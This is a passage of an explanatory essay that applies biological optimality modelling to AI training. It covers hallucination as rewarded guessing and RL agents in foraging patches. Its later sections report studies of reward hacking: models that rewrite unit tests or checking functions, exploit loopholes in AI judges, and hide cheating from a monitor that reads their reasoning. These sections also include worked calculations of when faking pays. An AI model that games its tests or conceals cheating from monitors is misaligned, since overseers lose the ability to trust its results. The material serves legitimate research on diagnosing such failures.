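Another way to test the model is to check its parts directly. Potochnik describes how Parker did this for a different decision of the male dung fly, how long to wait at a cow pat for females. Males differ widely in how long they wait. Parker measured how often females arrive at pats of different ages and how long it takes to find a new pat, and found that the observed spread of waiting times gave all the males the same opportunity to reproduce. A stable mixture of waiting times requires this equality, and Parker confirmed it from the payoffs, not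 just from the waiting times.

### Strong and weak uses of a model

The evidence a biologist needs depends on the claim being made. In what Potochnik calls the strong use of an optimality model, the biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on the trait. This requires the close match between prediction and observation that Orzack and Sober ask for, correct costs and benefits in the model, and enough time for the population to reach equilibrium.

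What a successful prediction shows also depends on which options the model includes. Potochnik gives the hypothetical example that running on two legs might be better for kangaroos than hopping. The first steps toward running would make a kangaroo worse at getting around, so selection would not produce running. A model that included running might describe its advantages correctly and still be of little use, because it would predict something very unlikely to evolve. A model limited to different ways of hopping could fit well. But if peculiarities of the kangaroo's own development rule out other gaits, Potochnik would count them as important influences, and the strong claim would fail despite the fit.

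Chance can be essential to the history of a trait that perfectly matches an optimality model's prediction. Zhang discusses Sewall Wright's theory that random drift sometimes carries a small population through a stage of lower fitness, after which selection raises its fitness. A model that compared only the options near the end point would correctly predict the final trait. But the population would not have got there without drift, and Zhang argues that it makes no sense to ask whether drift or selection was the more important cause.

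In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly represents selection's part in producing the trait. Drift or genetic limits may have moved the trait somewhat away from the prediction. Potochnik thinks most biologists intend the weak use, because they usually test the assumed costs and benefits and whether the trait is heritable, and rarely whether it is exactly optimal. Biologists can also use models for a still weaker purpose, to explore whether selection could have produced a trait at all.

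The weak use of an optimality model is easier to defend, but it makes a fit less informative. If a moderate misfit isn't enough to reject the model, a moderate fit is only weak evidence for it, and most of the evidence has to come from independent checks on the model's parts. Even widespread success in the weak use would show only that selection often plays some role.

A model can be useful in this way even when it fits badly. When Werren's model of second broods in *Nasonia* did poorly in Orzack's experiments, Orzack suggested that a female responds, imprecisely, to a chemical signal left by the previous mother. A small first brood leaves a weak signal, so the second female may miss it and lay mostly daughters. If a tenth of the first mother's eggs are male, the optimum for the second mother is about 22 percent sons, whether both mothers lay 10 eggs or both lay 40. Under Orzack's explanation,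 second mothers should have a higher percentage of sons when both lay 40, because the signal is stronger.

### Does the model describe a cause?

Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, argues that an accurate prediction is not enough for an explanation, and that optimality models do not trace causes. One of his examples is a model of the lapwing, a bird that walks a few paces, stops, and looks for insects. A longer walk takes it to ground it hasn't searched, but the benefit levels off once it has moved the width of its field of view, and each step uses energy. The model finds the distance with the greatest net benefit, and biologists assume that the population will evolve toward it.

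This calculation doesn't describe what happened to any generation of lapwings. Rice compares it to other equilibrium explanations, which show where a system will settle without following its path there. The shape of a bowl explains why a marble is at the bottom, even if we don't know where someone dropped it. Rice adds that a trade-off between finding fresh ground and saving energy is not an event, so it can't be a cause in the way a hard winter is.

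Some philosophers would disagree. Rice accepts that a different behavior would evolve if the trade-off were different, and on the interventionist view of causation that the Stanford entry discusses, this kind of dependence can be enough to make something a cause. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a cause. Either way, as Rice points out, a model that describes only the end point can't show that a particular population reached it through selection, so biologists need separate evidence about the population's history.

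### Three things at stake

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three views that people call adaptationism, and a successful prediction matters differently to each of them.

Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection by itself largely explains most traits. A successful prediction is only one case in favor of this view, and it counts only if an equally simple model without selection does worse.

Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that explaining the apparent design of organisms is the most important problem in biology, and that selection explains it. This could be true even if selection were rare. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that Richard Dawkins holds this view without holding empirical adaptationism. Dawkins can accept that chance accounts for most molecular variation, because nobody claims that chance explains the eye. Fifty foraging models would therefore do little to support or weaken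 this view, whether they succeeded or failed. Its weak point is the assumption that design matters more than other questions, such as why there are so many species. Godfrey-Smith thinks this assumption has more to do with ideas about biology's place in science and culture than with biological data.

Methodological adaptationism is only the advice to look for adaptations first. A successful model is one case in which the advice worked, but a failed model can be as useful if the size of the misfit leads someone to discover a genetic limit they would otherwise have missed. Ernst Mayr defended the advice on the grounds that asking what an organ is for had driven every advance in physiology. Lewontin, one of its critics, has suggested that biology has outgrown it. Counting successful optimality models can't settle whether the advice is good, because that depends on what biologists would have found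 by starting elsewhere.

### What genetics and comparisons add

An optimality model can show what a trait would be good for, but not whether offspring inherit it. Potochnik describes checking this by moving samples from populations that differ in the trait to the same environment. If the differences persist, they are probably genetic, and if they disappear, the animals were probably responding to local conditions. Finding no inherited differences within a population is harder to interpret, since selection may have removed them in the past. This genetic evidence also doesn't show what the trait is for, but a well-tested optimality model can help with that.

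Comparing species is another way to test what a trait is for. Godfrey-Smith cites a study by Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey of why male and female primates differ in size. The difference could come from competition between males or from the sexes using different resources, and the comparison supported competition. But related species are not fully independent evidence. If ten fig wasp species all inherited their response to other mothers from one ancestor, they are closer to one case than to ten. Godfrey-Smith suggests looking for a species that lives like a distant relative and unlike a close one. If its trait resembles the distant relative's, selection has probably overcome shared ancestry.

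These comparisons usually test only the direction of a difference, but biologists can also use a model to predict its size. Suppose that in most species of a group of dung flies, males search and guard for 155 minutes and mate for about 42, and that one species now lives where females are so plentiful that males search and guard for only 30 minutes. If its gain curve is the same, the model predicts that its males will mate for about 24 minutes. If they had simply inherited their mating time from the common ancestor, they would mate for about 42 minutes. If they had only a general tendency to hurry when females are plentiful, they would mate for less time, but we couldn't predict how much less. An observed average close to 24 minutes would therefore be much better evidence than either the original fit or the comparison alone.

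## Working out the reward-optimal behavior of a trained AI system

To calculate how long a dung fly should mate, Parker had to assume that selection had favored fertilizing the most eggs per minute. Developers of an AI system wrote the scoring rule themselves, so they can often skip that assumption and calculate the reward optimum, the behavior that would earn the most reward.

### Carrying the method over

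The options are the actions open to the system. For a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, they are all the replies it could give, which a researcher would usually group into a few kinds, such as answering a question or declining to. As in biology, leaving out an option can produce the wrong optimum. If a system that writes programs can also edit the tests that grade them, a researcher who omits editing will miscalculate the system's best behavior.

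The currency is the reward, averaged over the tasks in the training environment. As with the fig wasps, a mistake on a rare task has little effect on the average, so training does little to correct it. Many training methods also discount future rewards, in which case the currency gives less weight to a reward the more steps the system must wait for it.

The constraints fall under ability, information and exploration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of limited ability in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. No plausible reward favors those answers over 1. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter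 by letter and counted correctly. Loosening the suspected constraint removed the error, which is the kind of independent check that Pierce and Ollason wanted from Cowie.

A lack of information limits a model when it has to answer a question about something missing from its training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. Exploration matters because training by reward can strengthen only behavior that the model has tried. It can't strengthen a good reply that the model never produces, just as natural selection can't spread a useful mutation that never arises.

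Researchers who calculate a reward optimum also assume that training will reach it. Like the phenotypic gambit, which lets biologists ignore genes, this assumption lets researchers ignore the learning algorithm, and it can fail in the same way.

### How much of the reward developers can read

For some training environments, the whole currency can be written in a line or two, such as one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Developers can also change the currency and retrain the system, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the dung fly with a different one.

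Most language models go through several stages of training, each with its own currency. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good replies and reward it for replies of its own. A behavior that earns no reward in the last stage may be left over from pretraining, so the researcher has to specify which stage's optimum they are calculating.

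The reward may also be learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. That model's score becomes the reward. Developers can compute the score for any reply, but they have no simple formula for finding the best one.

This kind of training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which changes the optimum. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the optimum for a choice between two actions. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each action by e^(βW), where W is the action's reward and β is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Młynarski and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to estimate how close an animal's behavior is to the optimum.

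Suppose that answering a certain kind of question loses 0.6 points on average, that declining scores 0, and that the starting model answers 90 percent of the time. The best policy still answers 73 percent of the time with β at 2, 31 percent with β at 5, and about 2 percent with β at 10. With β at 2, a researcher who forgot the penalty would conclude that training had failed, although the system would be at the optimum for the penalized score it was trained on.

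Researchers outside the company that trained a system often can't see its reward. Like biologists, they have to infer the currency from behavior, and they risk choosing one because it fits that behavior. The best tests therefore come from experiments in which the researchers set the reward themselves.

### When guessing pays

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

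They compare the model to a student taking an exam. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number the examiner chooses between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise say that it doesn't know. The table gives the expected score for answering.

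| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (wrong costs 1) | t = 0.75 (wrong costs 3) | t = 0.9 (wrong costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

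Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, t is 0 and guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a birthday picked at random is right about once in 365 tries, while abstaining always scores zero. At t = 0.75, a model that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks for comparing AI models. Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth scores replies on a scale, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty for a wrong answer to the instructions of existing benchmarks, so that the instructions show when a guess is worthwhile.

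This explanation is weakest in the step from benchmarks to training. Developers want to raise benchmark scores, but they may train on a different reward. If a company penalizes wrong answers in training, guessing every time is no longer optimal, however public tests are scored. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers optimize their models to do well on such tests, but their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment that trains a model under different penalties.

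The calculation also assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in ten language models, using answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared how strongly it favored its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an admission of ignorance. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned further toward answering the answerable one about 81 percent of the time. But they favored answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11 to 41 percent across models.

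Ignorance doesn't explain all of those errors. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program on the activity of a few of each model's internal components, and it was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at deciding whether to answer than the models' own preferences were. Some of the useful information was therefore present in the models but had too little effect on their replies. If right-or-wrong grading shaped the models, using that information would have earned no reward. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the reward, so they can't show that this is why it had so little effect.

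### Changing the payoff

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Granite and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They varied the reward for "I don't know", r, using four values between −0.5 and 0.3.

Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so a model should answer when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. The table compares this threshold with what the models did after training.

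| Reward for "I don't know" | Should answer if confidence is above | Granite: "I don't know" | Qwen: "I don't know" | Qwen: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 10.3% |

Both models said "I don't know" more often when the reward for it was higher, as the calculation predicts. The first row, where r is −0.5, is a sharper test. Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25 percent of the time, which is exactly the threshold for answering at that reward. A model at the optimum should therefore never need to decline, and neither model did.

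The other rows don't give an exact prediction, because Jha and colleagues didn't measure how sure the models were on each question. But we can compare what the trained models earned with what they could have earned. When r was 0.3, Granite declined every question and earned 0.30 on average. When r was 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions, getting 15 percent of all questions right and 6 percent wrong. The same behavior would have earned about 0.32 with r at 0.3. Declining every question was therefore not optimal, but the shortfall was so small that training would have had only a weak signal to correct it.

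Qwen seems to have erred the other way. With r at 0, it earned an average reward of about 0.29. The behavior it learned with r at 0.3 would have earned 0.38 under the same rule, so it was probably answering too often. But the test set had only around 100 questions, so the gap of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on mathematics problems without multiple-choice answers. With r at −0.25, it got 66 percent right and 34 percent wrong and never said "I don't know". Declining would have earned more reward on average on any problem where its chance of success was below 37.5 percent, and the 34 percent probably included many of these. They attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. Before training, Granite declined only about 3 problems in 10,000. Even with the eight attempts it got at each problem in training, it would decline at least once on only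 about one problem in 400, so there were almost no examples of declining to reinforce.

They then tried teaching Granite to decline before the reward training began, in one version by training it to say "I don't know" on questions it had previously got wrong. With r again at −0.25, this version ended up declining 81 percent of the mathematics problems, getting 9 percent right and 10 percent wrong. Its average reward was about −0.22, compared with 0.32 for the version that never declined.

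The same model, trained with the same reward, thus learned two very different policies depending on its earlier training. The version that looks more humble was much further from the reward optimum. A trained system may be unable to reach the best policy from where it starts, just as Potochnik's kangaroo can't get from hopping to running.

More exploration would bring a system closer to the reward optimum, which is good only if the reward measures what the developers want. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. In the model, when the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants makes the agents converge faster on the wrong behavior.

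### AI agents in feeding patches

A few researchers have trained AI agents on the patch problem, so that they can compare the agents' behavior with the predictions of the marginal value theorem, as biologists do with starlings. An early example is *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), in which agents moved around a simulated three-dimensional world containing two patches. The reward in a patch shrank by about 1 percent with each step an agent spent there, and the patch refilled as soon as the agent entered the other one. Each patch darkened as it ran down, so the agents could see how much it was still yielding.

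The researchers varied the distance between patches and how steeply the training discounted future rewards, training three agents at each of four discount settings. The agents stayed about 10 steps longer in a patch for each extra meter between patches. But like Cowie's great tits, they stayed longer than the theorem predicted, by 15.8 steps on average.

Discounting explains why. The theorem gives the stay that maximizes the long-run rate of gain, in which a reward counts the same whenever it comes. An agent that discounts future rewards gives less weight to the next patch, because it has to travel before collecting anything there. For a travel time of 58 steps, close to the agents' average, and a patch that declines at this rate, the theorem gives a best stay of about 91 steps. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 percent, the best stay rises to about 118 steps.

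When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the optimum using each agent's own discount, the average overstay fell from 15.8 steps to 0.9, which was not significantly different from zero. The agents that discounted least came closest to the original theorem, as they should have. This revision is better than Cowie's because the researchers had set the discount before training, so they didn't have to choose a value that fitted the stays.

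The match is still less exact than it sounds. With 12 agents, the average could be about 6 steps off in either direction. The agents also seemed to stay slightly too long at some distances and leave slightly too early at others, and these errors cancel when averaged over distances. Wispinski and colleagues also worked out the undiscounted optimum from the average reward each agent earned. That calculation tests whether an agent left at the right time given how well it moved, so an agent that took clumsy routes could still pass.

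*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compares how closely different kinds of agent match the theorem's predictions. The agents foraged in a two-dimensional world with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. One agent, DreamerV2, learned a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what it will see and what reward it will get after each action. Two others, PPO and R2D2, learned by trial and error without one.

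DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's predicted stay at all four distances, though it usually stayed somewhat too long. PPO stayed far too long at every distance. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. They attribute DreamerV2's remaining errors to its partial view of the world and to randomness in its choice of actions. They didn't correct for discounting, although their agents discounted too and Wispinski's results suggest that discounting alone would lengthen the stays.

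Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, and not reward maximization alone, drives efficient patch-leaving. The evidence for this is weak. They didn't tune any of the agents' settings, so PPO and R2D2 might have done better with tuning. Wispinski's agents, which like PPO and R2D2 had no world model, came close to the optimum.

Part of PPO's apparent error may also come from the researchers' assumption that travel time equals the straight-line distance between patches, since PPO wandered. With patches 3 squares apart, the theorem gives a best stay of about 24 steps for an agent that goes straight across, but about 69 for one that takes 30 steps to get there. Measuring PPO's actual travel times would show how much of the overstay wandering explains. It can't explain all of it, because PPO stayed longest where the patches were closest together.

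### Errors predicted from the text-prediction objective

An optimality argument can also start from pretraining. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should keep the habits of a text predictor when people use it for other tasks. They compared this to human back pain, which biologists have attributed partly to walking upright with a spine that evolved for life on four legs.

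"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that language models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple rare ones. It also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, suit this test well. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers. Explanations of ciphers often use shifts of 1 and 3, the latter because Julius Caesar used it. Decoding a shift of 2 takes no more skill than decoding a shift of 3, but people rarely use it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half of those with a shift of 13 and fewer than 3 percent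 for each of the remaining shifts.

The second prediction also held. With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13 percent when it was a jumble of words. Its mistakes were often fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something not exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," though it decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13.

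A perfect text predictor wouldn't make these mistakes, because only one sentence fits each coded message. McCoy and colleagues' argument is about a predictor that has learned the cipher imperfectly. Suppose the letters favor the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in ordinary text. A predictor that combined both sources of evidence would favor the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. The error is therefore the best choice given the currency and a constraint on the predictor's ability. If a researcher loosened that constraint, the effect of sentence probability should shrink.

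These predictions were risky, because if GPT-4 simply found larger shifts harder, a shift of 2 would be easier than a shift of 3. GPT-4 also did better with the more common order when sorting words. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in web text than reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32 percent in reverse. For numbers, people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

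But the fit is only qualitative. McCoy and colleagues had to use a public collection of web text to estimate how common each cipher was, and that collection may differ from OpenAI's training data. In the public collection, a shift of 13 was by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents, which is reasonable but untested.

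No pattern links a person to a birthday, so a model can't infer a birthday it hasn't seen in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a pretrained model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give wrong birthdays at least about 20 percent of the time. These errors are expected before any later stage of training rewards guessing, so a wrong birthday could come from pretraining, from right-or-wrong grading, or from both. Researchers can tell by changing the later reward and seeing how many of the errors disappear.

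Later training can also remove errors that pretraining left behind. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple prompts, and noted that asking models to work step by step can make them much more accurate. DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters fits this, since it wrote out the steps. But success on this one task doesn't show whether such models still do worse on rare ciphers or unlikely sentences.

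### When copies succeed or fail together

The calculations so far assume that training favors whatever earns the most reward on average. Brennan and colleagues argue that the optimum can differ when developers copy successful agents and discard the rest. In their model, an agent chooses between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose the other action leave no successors.

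Suppose the environment rewards doing the task 80 percent of the time and obeying the rule the other 20 percent. A copy that always does the task is most likely to be rewarded, but if all copies do this, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies do the task and 20 percent obey the rule, although each copy is then rewarded only 68 percent of the time. As with Hamilton's wasps, what is best for the individual differs from what is best for the group, but here selection favors the group.

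So it matters which kind of selection a real training process resembles. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in a simulated version of their environment. Networks that learned by repeating their own rewarded actions moved toward always choosing the action that was rewarded more often, which is the optimum for an individual. Networks trained to predict which action would be rewarded, and retrained on their whole history, came close to choosing each action in proportion to how often it was rewarded. Most reward training of language models is more like the first method, so average reward seems the right currency to start with.

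One testable prediction of their theory concerns an agent that learns to obey a rule in an environment that rewards conduct, then trains in a "sandbox" that rewards only the task. If the agent learns by keeping count of all its experience, then after n lessons in conduct it should take about n sandbox trials to favor breaking the rule. But its first violation should come much sooner. Its chance of a violation on the kth sandbox trial is roughly k/n, and over the first k trials these chances add up to about k²/(2n). The chance of at least one violation therefore reaches one half after about √(2n ln 2) trials. With 139 lessons, that is about 14 trials, while the agent should take about 139 to favor breaking the rule.

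The theory also predicts that memory matters, and results from the small networks support this. After 139 lessons in each situation and then 21 sandbox trials, the counting rule gives about a 13 percent chance of breaking the rule. A prediction network retrained on its full history broke the rule 12 percent of the time. After 3.5 sandbox trials per situation, similar networks trained only on their latest experience broke it more than 97 percent of the time.

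Another prediction is that an agent that weighs the task against the rule using fixed weights will break the rule more often as the task becomes more valuable, even where nobody rewards breaking it. Brennan and colleagues propose testing this with a language model by holding the rule fixed and raising the task's value, along with the sandbox test, but have not run the experiment. They also note that the matching result depends on their assumptions. If copies that choose the wrong action still leave some successors, or if different copies face different outcomes, the best policy may again be to choose the same action every time.

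## Sorting AI failures by comparing them with the reward optimum

Developers often see a failure first and then want to know where it came from. The calculation in the last section can help if they use it to work out how much reward the failure would have earned in training.

### Comparing two rewards

Suppose a system that writes programs sometimes submits one that only appears to work. A researcher collects examples of this failure and of the system's honest attempts at the same tasks, scores both with the grader from training, and compares the averages. The honest attempts should include the system's mistakes, because a perfect program isn't an option if the system can't write it.

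*SimHack* (2026), a study of when reward hacking begins, uses a reward simple enough to work out the optimum by hand. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles, and 3 more if it passes either the full set of tests or a weaker check with a loophole. In one version, the system can write the checking function. In another, the check runs only the examples in the problem statement, so a program can pass by memorizing them. Suppose every program compiles, the system solves 30 percent of the problems honestly, and its hacks work 90 percent of the time. Honest attempts then average 1.4 points and hacks 3.2. On problems that the system always solves, honest attempts would average 3.5, so hacking would fall short of the optimum.

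The comparison suggests one of four diagnoses:

| Reward for the failure in training | When the failure appears | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| More than honest attempts earn | More often as training goes on | Exploited reward |
| Less than honest attempts earn | Irregularly, varying from run to run | Malfunction or lack of skill |
| As much as the intended behavior in training, but less in the new setting | When conditions differ from training | Goal misgeneralization |
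| Less than honest attempts earn | Steadily, in run after run | Inherited habit or another cause |

A system that guesses when its answers are graded only as right or wrong is exploiting its reward. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns an aim that coincided with the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in a new setting where the two differ. Developers need to tell these failures apart because they have different remedies. Changing the scoring rule can remove an exploited reward, but it won't give a system a skill it lacks.

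### A faked solution

Suppose a program earns 1 point for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and the system's honest programs pass 40 percent of the time. The system can also fake a solution, say by altering the tests. A fake passes 95 percent of the time if the grader doesn't notice it, and costs 1 point if the grader does. If the grader catches a fraction c of fakes, faking earns on average

0.95(1 − c) − c = 0.95 − 1.95c.

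Honest attempts earn 0.4, so faking pays as long as c is below 0.55/1.95, or about 28 percent.

If a system fakes solutions under a grader that catches 10 percent of fakes, the natural diagnosis is that it is exploiting its reward. A researcher can test this by changing the chance that the grader catches a fake and retraining the system from the same starting point, much as Kacelnik changed his starlings' travel time by moving the mealworm dispenser. Retraining is necessary because the system keeps its old policy until new rewards change it.

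The table shows what to expect if the system faked 5 percent of its solutions before reward training. The last column uses the formula for training that penalizes drift from the starting model, with β = 10.

| Chance of catching a fake | Average reward for faking | Share of solutions faked after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 21% |
| 28% | 0.40 | 5% |
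| 40% | 0.17 | 0.5% |

Because of the penalty, faking declines gradually as the grader catches more fakes, instead of stopping once it catches 28 percent. But training should still raise the rate of faking above 5 percent when the grader catches fewer than 28 percent of fakes, and lower it below 5 percent when the grader catches more. If the rate stayed about the same however many fakes the grader caught, something other than the reward would be responsible.

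The researcher can also vary the difficulty of the tasks. If honest programs pass only 10 percent of the time, faking earns more reward than honest work as long as the grader catches less than about 44 percent of fakes. If honest programs pass 70 percent of the time, that threshold falls to about 13 percent. If the grader catches 20 percent of fakes, a system should therefore learn to fake hard tasks and do easy ones honestly.

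### A weak grader and a strict one

A graph in *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows a result of this kind for two copies of an OpenAI model learning to program. The copy trained with a weak grader came to cheat in nearly 80 percent of attempts, while the copy trained with a strong grader hardly cheated at all. The original experiment is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which took the cheating model from earlier work by Baker and colleagues. The model belonged to the o3-mini family, and its weak grader did not detect when it modified the unit tests, the small tests that check each part of a program. The comparison model trained on the same kinds of programming tasks for the same number of steps.

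Because the grader was the main difference, this is good evidence that the weak grader's reward produced the cheating. But two graders can show only the direction of the effect, since the point where cheating stops could lie anywhere between them. The size of the penalty matters too. Xu describes the strong grader as penalizing test manipulation, while Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues call it only "stricter". In the invented example, a grader that subtracts a point for each fake it catches has to catch 28 percent of fakes to remove the advantage of faking, while one that gives them no points has to catch 58 percent.

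Xu also describes a follow-up by Baker and colleagues, who added a penalty whenever a second model, reading the first one's written reasoning, flagged an attempt to cheat. The trained model passed the tests honestly more often than before. It still cheated, but the second model almost never flagged its reasoning.

The result makes sense if the researcher includes concealed faking among the options. Suppose the grader in the example catches 60 percent of open fakes and 5 percent of concealed ones. Open faking then earns −0.22 on average, honest work 0.40 and concealed faking 0.85. A researcher who left out concealment would predict that the penalty makes the system honest. Caraco's spider model similarly left out the option of moving after a failure.

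Xu's main result is a proof that when two actions tie for the best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other. In the example, faking is optimal when the grader catches 27 percent of fakes, and honesty is optimal when it catches 29 percent. Xu also proves that rewarding the system for keeping its choices varied makes the change gradual. In the table above, a penalty for drift has a similar effect.

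Xu tried this on a large model by slightly changing one of its three rewards, and found large differences on tests of safety and human values. However, Xu compared only one model for each version of the reward. Xu acknowledges that random noise in training also makes runs differ, so measuring how much of the difference came from the change would require repeated runs with each reward.

### Taking the loophole away

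Researchers can also remove the loophole without changing the trained system. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one set of mathematics problems, they disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. For comparison, they trained other models on the same tasks without the loopholes.

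They then replaced the ID number with a wrong answer. A model that had solved the problem should be unaffected, while one that was copying should fail. The model trained with the hints did fail, both when the hint was wrong and when it was missing. For the other loophole, they rescored the same answers with a grader that accepted only correct ones. Neither test depends on interpreting the model's reasoning, which is useful because the reasoning often looked normal. One model worked through a problem in the usual way, then added a minus sign to its final answer.

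A model can also stop exploiting a loophole that still exists. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the training instructions told two models that they could rewrite the function that checked their answers. Both did so nearly 100 percent of the time in training. They almost stopped when the researchers removed that sentence from the instructions, although rewriting the function would presumably still have worked. Training had strengthened the hack only when the sentence was present. A developer who tested such a model without the sentence would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the training reward was sound.

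### Predicting which loophole a system will find

A stronger test is to predict the failure before training begins. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with a small language model that learned mathematics from rewards given by another AI model, the judge. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, and one accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63 percent of problems.

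Training can strengthen only answers that the model already gives, so the model may not learn the reward optimum, which is the nonsense answer the judge accepts most often. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the judge's acceptance rate for each answer by the model's rate of producing it, and they call the result exposure. An answer that the model gives 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time will earn more rewards at first than one that the model gives 1 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of the time.

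The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. In 12 of them, the model learned to exploit the judge, and each time it started with the answer that had the highest exposure. The acceptance rate alone identified that answer in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's own rate did so in 2. In six later runs, the researchers chose pairs of answers for which exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions, and recorded their predictions beforehand. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which answer the model would exploit first and roughly when the exploitation would start.

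In four other runs, they blocked one nonsense answer and predicted which one the model would switch to, and they were right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted answer on 30 percent of problems, but it already accepted 26 percent of the model's ordinary answers, so switching would have earned little extra reward. Reward favors a failure only if it earns more than what the system would otherwise do, and exposure doesn't account for this.

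Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which fits the faked-solution example. The training method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the attempts, so an accepted nonsense answer scored well above the average and training reinforced it considerably. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two-thirds, so the same reward had less than half the effect.

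In some runs, the model found one loophole and later switched to another answer that the judge accepted more often. A system can therefore be exploiting its reward without having found the best exploit, and a researcher who compares its behavior only with the optimum might not notice.

The study's main weakness is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the nonsense answers in an earlier stage of training. Without this, the model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. They also tested only one small model, on one kind of mathematics problem.

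### When reward rises much faster than accuracy

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. For questions about charts, one reward depended only on the answer's format. During training, that reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

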